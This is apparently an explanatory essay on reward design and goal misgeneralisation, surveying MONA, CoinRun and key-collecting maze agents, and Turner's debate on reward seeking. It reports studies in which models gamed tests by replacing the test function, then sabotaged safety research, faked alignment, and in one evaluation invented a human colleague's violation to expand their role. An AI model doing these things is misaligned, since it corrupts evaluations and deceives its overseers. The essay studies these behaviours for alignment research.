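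How bad steps are detected also matters. In another experiment, Li and Shi compared a fixed rule with a copy of the model acting as judge. The judge caught every violation, but about 6% of its flags were false. The agent trained with the rule averaged 0.38 violations per episode and solved 33% of its tasks, while the agent trained with the judge averaged 0.94 and solved none. There were only three runs, and the spread of the 33% suggests that one run always succeeded and the other two never did. Still, the result raises a concern about MONA, which relies on an overseer's judgement wherever no fixed rule exists.

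### Progress that never happens

Rewards for progress can fail without any hacking, simply because the agent makes no measurable progress. For software repairs, the obvious measure of progress is the share of failing tests that the agent has fixed. Li and Shi looked at 48 repair tasks and found that two-thirds had only one failing test, so partial progress was impossible. On the rest, a model with 30 billion parameters made 156 attempts and fixed no tests. Every attempt scored 0 for both progress and result, so training on either reward would have taught the model nothing.

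In theorem proving, partial progress was common. Each proof step can reduce the number of statements left to prove, and a program can verify the reduction. When rewarded for these reductions, a 4-billion-parameter model reached a 90% success rate after an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 when rewarded for the result alone. Both versions eventually solved everything. Li and Shi had seen a much larger improvement in a single early run, but it reversed when they repeated the run. They suggest sampling a few attempts before training to see whether their progress scores differ.

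### Paying for each test passed

A direct comparison of sparse and dense rewards found almost no difference in safety. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a model with 4 billion parameters on programming problems. The sparse reward gave 3 points only if the model passed every test, while the dense reward gave a share of the 3 points for each test passed. With either reward, the model could earn all 3 points by replacing the function that ran the tests.

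When the model was rewarded per test, hacking took over slightly later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. By the end of training, the two versions hacked about equally often. Rewarding per test didn't delay the model's first hack, but those early hacks stood out less from honest attempts.

Suppose that among 16 attempts, 3 are correct, 1 is a hack, 6 pass four-fifths of the tests and 6 pass none. With an all-or-nothing reward, the hack gets an advantage of 1.73. With a reward for each test passed, the group's average is higher and the hack's advantage drops to 1.04, so training still reinforces the hack, but more slowly.

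This is weak evidence about rewarding steps in general, because each passed test is still a partial result. Nobody judged how the model wrote its program, and replacing the test function worked equally well against both rewards.

### Which argument applies to which task

The case for rewarding results is strongest when a program verifies the agent's proof, or when the agent's code runs in a sealed environment with tests it can't tamper with. The agent can't damage anything around it or influence the verdict, so an unusual method does no harm. Step rewards may still be worth adding to speed up training, but they give the agent more ways to hack the reward, and MONA would rule out good solutions that the overseer doesn't understand.

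An agent with access to real accounts or files can do damage while still reaching a good result. If the dangerous actions are few and a program can detect them, adding penalties for them to the reward for the result is an easy improvement. But the penalties cover only the actions someone has listed. The loan task had both a reward for the result and a penalty for a known bad step, and the model still used nationality in a form that the monitor didn't detect. Penalties are therefore most reliable when breaking the rule doesn't help the agent succeed, or when the forbidden action can't be disguised.

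The case for rewarding steps is strongest when the result arrives too late, or when the agent can influence the people and instruments that measure it. The conditions are hard to meet, because the overseer must understand each step well enough to judge it in advance, and no reward for the eventual result can flow back to earlier steps. A designer who scores each step but trains the agent to maximize the total score, as is usual, takes on the extra work of supervising steps without getting the safety benefit.

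Whether the lost performance is worth it depends on how bad the hidden failures are. Suppose that in every 1,000 attempts, an agent given ordinary training completes 800 tasks but causes one harm that nobody notices, while an agent trained with MONA completes 700 and causes none. Ordinary training is better only if 100 completed tasks are worth more than avoiding one such harm. That may well be true for an agent that sorts photographs, but probably not for one that approves loans.

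## Can an AI come to pursue a subgoal for its own sake?

Simple game-playing agents have come to pursue subgoals for their own sake. In one experiment, agents that earned rewards only for opening chests also collected keys that they had no chests for. It is harder to tell whether language models form lasting aims in this way. Some models that learned to cheat on programming tests went on to misbehave on unrelated tasks, but the size of this effect varies a lot between experiments.

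An agent may collect a key because the designer rewards it for doing so, or because the key opens a chest that gives a reward. The problem arises when the agent keeps collecting keys after they stop bringing any reward, directly or indirectly. This can happen even if the designer never rewarded collecting keys.

In a better-known argument about subgoals, Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) holds that AI systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Such a system values resources only as a means, so it would lose interest in them if they stopped being useful. But the two problems can combine, because an agent that collects keys for their own sake can use resources just as well as one with a sensible goal.

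### Keys without chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in computer-generated mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent got a reward for opening a chest, which used up one key, but none for picking up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio.

Suppose a training maze has 3 keys and 6 chests, and a test maze has 6 keys and 3 chests. The table compares an agent that takes only the keys it can use with one that takes every key.

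| Agent | Training maze | Test maze |
|---|---|---|
| takes only useful keys | 3 keys, 3 chests opened | 3 keys, 3 chests opened |
| takes every key | 3 keys, 3 chests opened | 6 keys, 3 chests opened, but later |

Both agents do the same things in training and earn the same reward, so the reward can't select for one over the other. In the test, the trained agent behaved like the one in the second row and went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying, and left a chest unopened.

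Langosco and colleagues don't report how often either of these things happened. They show only that the average return was much lower in the test mazes, which may be partly because of how many chests an agent could open there. Collecting useless keys wouldn't necessarily have reduced an agent's discounted reward much. With the discount factor used in training, 0.999, a 100-step detour lowers the value of the next chest by about 10%.

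*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the same comparison in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, and in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. When keys are scarce, even an agent rewarded for every key will eventually open chests. When keys are plentiful, that agent makes long detours to collect them first. Only the mazes with plentiful keys clearly show what the agent has learned to pursue.

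Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to seek keys because it came across keys more often than it opened chests. They expect agents generally to adopt substitutes for the goal that correlate with reward in training, are easy to learn and occur often. Designers look for the same qualities in a subgoal reward, so a good subgoal is also a likely candidate for the agent to mistake for the goal.

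### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment in the same paper uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin had some influence, because the agent missed it less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

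Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent's skills carry over to a new situation, but it pursues a different goal there from the one that training rewarded. An agent that forgot how to jump would also fail to get the coin, but it would do less harm than one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the original experiment and got the same result. When they placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere. These results are encouraging, but someone had to realise that the coin's position mattered. In a task with hundreds of regularities, a designer may not know which ones to break.

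Another approach is to let the agent keep learning in the new situation. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with a method called ACE pursued the coin correctly after practising on test levels without reward information. The method required access to the new levels, but the designer didn't need to label them.

### A correct reward and a wrong aim

A survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues lists goal misgeneralisation among terms that are synonymous with reward hacking or closely related to it. But in reward hacking, the agent earns a high reward while doing badly at the task. In the coin and key experiments, the reward was correct, and the agent earned less of it in the test than it could have.

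Correcting the reward therefore doesn't solve this problem. Potential-based shaping doesn't either, since it guarantees only that the best policy stays the best. The two key-collecting policies are equally good on the training mazes, so the guarantee doesn't determine which one an agent will learn. If the potential rises with each key, shaping could even make the agent more likely to learn the wrong one, though Langosco and colleagues didn't test this.

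A reward can also be wrong because its designer has confused means with ends. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. A designer who rewards collecting keys because keys are usually useful makes this mistake. An agent that collects useless keys while they are still rewarded is doing what the reward favours. We can tell whether it also pursues keys for their own sake only after the reward for them stops.

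### Do trained systems seek reward?

Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so a capable system might end up seeking reward itself. Suppose a model practises on 100 tasks. It can get the reward on 95 of them by doing the task, but on the other 5 only by fooling the checker. A model that always tries to do the task gets at most 95 rewards, while one that does whatever brings reward can get all 100. Training therefore favours seeking reward, provided the model ever tries it.

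Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the step from earning reward to seeking it. His essay is about policy-gradient methods, a family that includes group-relative training. They change a policy's parameters θ roughly in the direction of

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where A is the advantage of action a in state s. Nothing in the formula requires the policy to represent the reward or aim at it.

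Turner's example is an AI that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Training strengthens the parts of the network that recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the AI later finds out about the button, it has no particular reason to press it, because it never earned a reward by doing so. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He later said this isn't true in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

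He replies that the argument from selection would also imply that people's goal is genetic fitness, since evolution selected them for it, but people don't generally have that goal. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If the goal is the only red object in training, for example, an agent that seeks red objects does just as well as one that seeks reward.

This reply is strongest when doing the task always earns the reward and nothing else does. When the checker is faulty, as it is in 5 of the 100 tasks, a model that only tries to do the task earns less reward than one that exploits the fault. Even then, a model can earn the extra reward by learning a particular trick, without learning to pursue reward in general.

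Turner still thinks intelligent agents will probably care about reward to some extent, but not mainly. A wide range of training tasks could strengthen any concern with reward, since that concern would be useful in all of them, while knowing how to handle rubbish helps in only one. He had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. This is a large gap, because such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning could strengthen a concern with reward from the start.

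According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the writer Gwern replied to Turner that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. This is clearly true of a program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the best one, so the dispute is partly about which algorithms matter.

Under both views, an agent that also gets a small reward for each key will collect keys as long as the reward continues. The views differ on what the agent will do once it knows the reward has stopped.

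| Change | An agent that seeks reward | An agent that has learned to seek keys |
|---|---|---|
| keys stop giving a reward | stops collecting keys | goes on collecting keys |
| coins give the reward instead | collects coins | goes on collecting keys |
| the agent can edit its own score | edits it | has no use for the option |

In Turner's view, the agent might learn to seek keys, but it might instead learn to seek chests, or to take keys only in certain kinds of room. He claims that what the agent seeks depends on what training has strengthened, and that we can't infer it from the reward.

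The maze agent fits this view, but it wasn't a fair test of the alternative. It saw only the screen and had stopped learning, so it couldn't have found out that the rewards had changed. After training ends, such an agent only chooses actions, whereas people learn and act at the same time. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent aims for from the measures of its success. In the maze, success was measured by opened chests, but the agent came to aim for keys.

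### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

For a language model that writes programs, passing the tests is a subgoal of producing working software. A model that learns to pass them by cheating may also become misaligned in other ways. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

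*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or by training it on made-up documents. They then trained it on programming tasks where the cheats worked and tested it on six unrelated evaluations. Models that had learned to cheat sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their trainers' aims. When the instructions during training presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but didn't become broadly misaligned.

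This last result bears on the dispute about reward because the cheats earned the same reward with or without permission, yet the models behaved differently elsewhere. That is hard to explain if training simply makes a model pursue reward. It makes more sense if what a model learns from cheating depends on how it understands the cheating, so that cheating with permission reinforces following instructions rather than breaking rules.

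The study leaves room for doubt. Anthropic's training tasks and model weights aren't public, so others can't check whether the result depends on them. The researchers also gave the model documents explaining how to cheat, and these may themselves have taught it to associate cheating with bad behaviour.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models. When the instructions described the cheats but told the models not to use them, the models still learned to cheat in most runs. But the average rate of misbehaviour was only 6.4% in the worst of these runs. After training on documents, it reached 12.8%, mostly because of one evaluation in which an AI trading assistant can expand its own role if it invents a violation by a human colleague. One model invented a violation in 65% of its attempts in one run and 39% in another.

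Two of the models misbehaved more after reading the documents but before practising cheating, so cheating can't explain the whole increase. Golechha and colleagues also found that the original evaluations sometimes counted gibberish or confusion from small models as misalignment, and they used a stricter judge.

Permission to cheat had no clear benefit in their experiment, and models given permission had the highest rates on two evaluations. However, they trained only one small model, only once with each instruction, and penalised it for drifting from its original behaviour. They later found that removing this penalty may produce more misalignment, which would make any benefit of permission easier to see.

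In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect with a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with wrong tests, so only cheating earned a reward, and repeated the training five times for each condition. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, while models that had permission to cheat scored about the same as those that had never learned to cheat.

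They then tried giving permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 documents before reinforcement learning. The documents presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably and defended this view in debates. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55 in four runs) than those of cheating models that had neither the documents nor permission (0.25 to 0.36).

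Another experiment used about 19,000 documents that described cheating models as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to cheat. Without the documents, learning to cheat had no such effect. Much as in the coin and key experiments, the reward alone didn't determine what the model learned. Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association but can't easily break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested this on one model in one environment.

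Permission may also work less well than it seems. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. If that applies to permission, a model could pass ordinary evaluations and still misbehave in situations that resemble its training.

A model that cheats isn't necessarily deceitful more generally. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity in two small models that had learned to rewrite their tests. Cheating correlated much more strongly with a pattern for taking shortcuts than with one for deception. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some models learn little more than an easy way to pass the tests.

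### An end or a habit?

An agent that collects useless keys might be pursuing keys as an end, or it might have a habit, meaning it responds to a situation the same way whatever the result. One test is to block its usual route and see whether it finds a different one. Another is to make the subgoal useless and see whether the agent stops.

| Why the agent collects keys | The usual route is blocked, but keys are still useful | The agent knows that keys are now useless |
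|---|---|---|
| as a means | finds another route | stops |
| as an end | finds another route | goes on |
| out of habit | repeats the old moves | goes on |

Only an agent that pursues keys for their own sake both finds a new route to them and keeps pursuing them once they are useless. A designer could then measure the strength of this aim by how much reward the agent gives up to get another key.

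The maze agent reached keys in mazes it had never seen, so it hadn't just memorised a route. But a simple rule such as "move towards the nearest key" would produce the same behaviour, and the agent had no way to learn that keys had become useless. It pursued keys flexibly enough to cause trouble, but the experiment doesn't show whether it pursued them for their own sake in any stronger sense.

The coin agent seemed to aim at moving right more than at reaching a particular place. When Langosco and colleagues made it possible to walk through the wall at the end of the level, the agent did so all 114 times it got there and kept moving right. The part of the agent that estimates value gave its highest scores just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The part that chooses actions had learned something different, and neither part had learned to value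 the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also use a mathematical test of whether behaviour is directed at a goal. It asks which of two explanations makes an observed path τ more likely: an agent heading for some square on a grid, or a device that reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. If both are equally likely beforehand, the probability of an agent is

$$p(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) + p_{\text{device}}(\tau)}$$

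The result was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random unless they happened to cross a memorised route. The researchers generated these paths from rules instead of recording trained agents, so the results are better evidence that the test works than evidence about the coin or key agents. The test also doesn't distinguish between an agent that pursues a square as a means and one that pursues it as an end, since both can take a direct path to it.

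A language model is easier to test in one respect, because a designer can tell it that a milestone no longer counts. If the model keeps pursuing the milestone, the designer still has to rule out that it misunderstood or didn't believe the message. The designer also has to watch what the model does, rather than only ask about its aims. Jose and Stastny's models said what the documents had taught them about cheating, but learning to cheat still changed their behaviour in ways one wouldn't expect from those statements.
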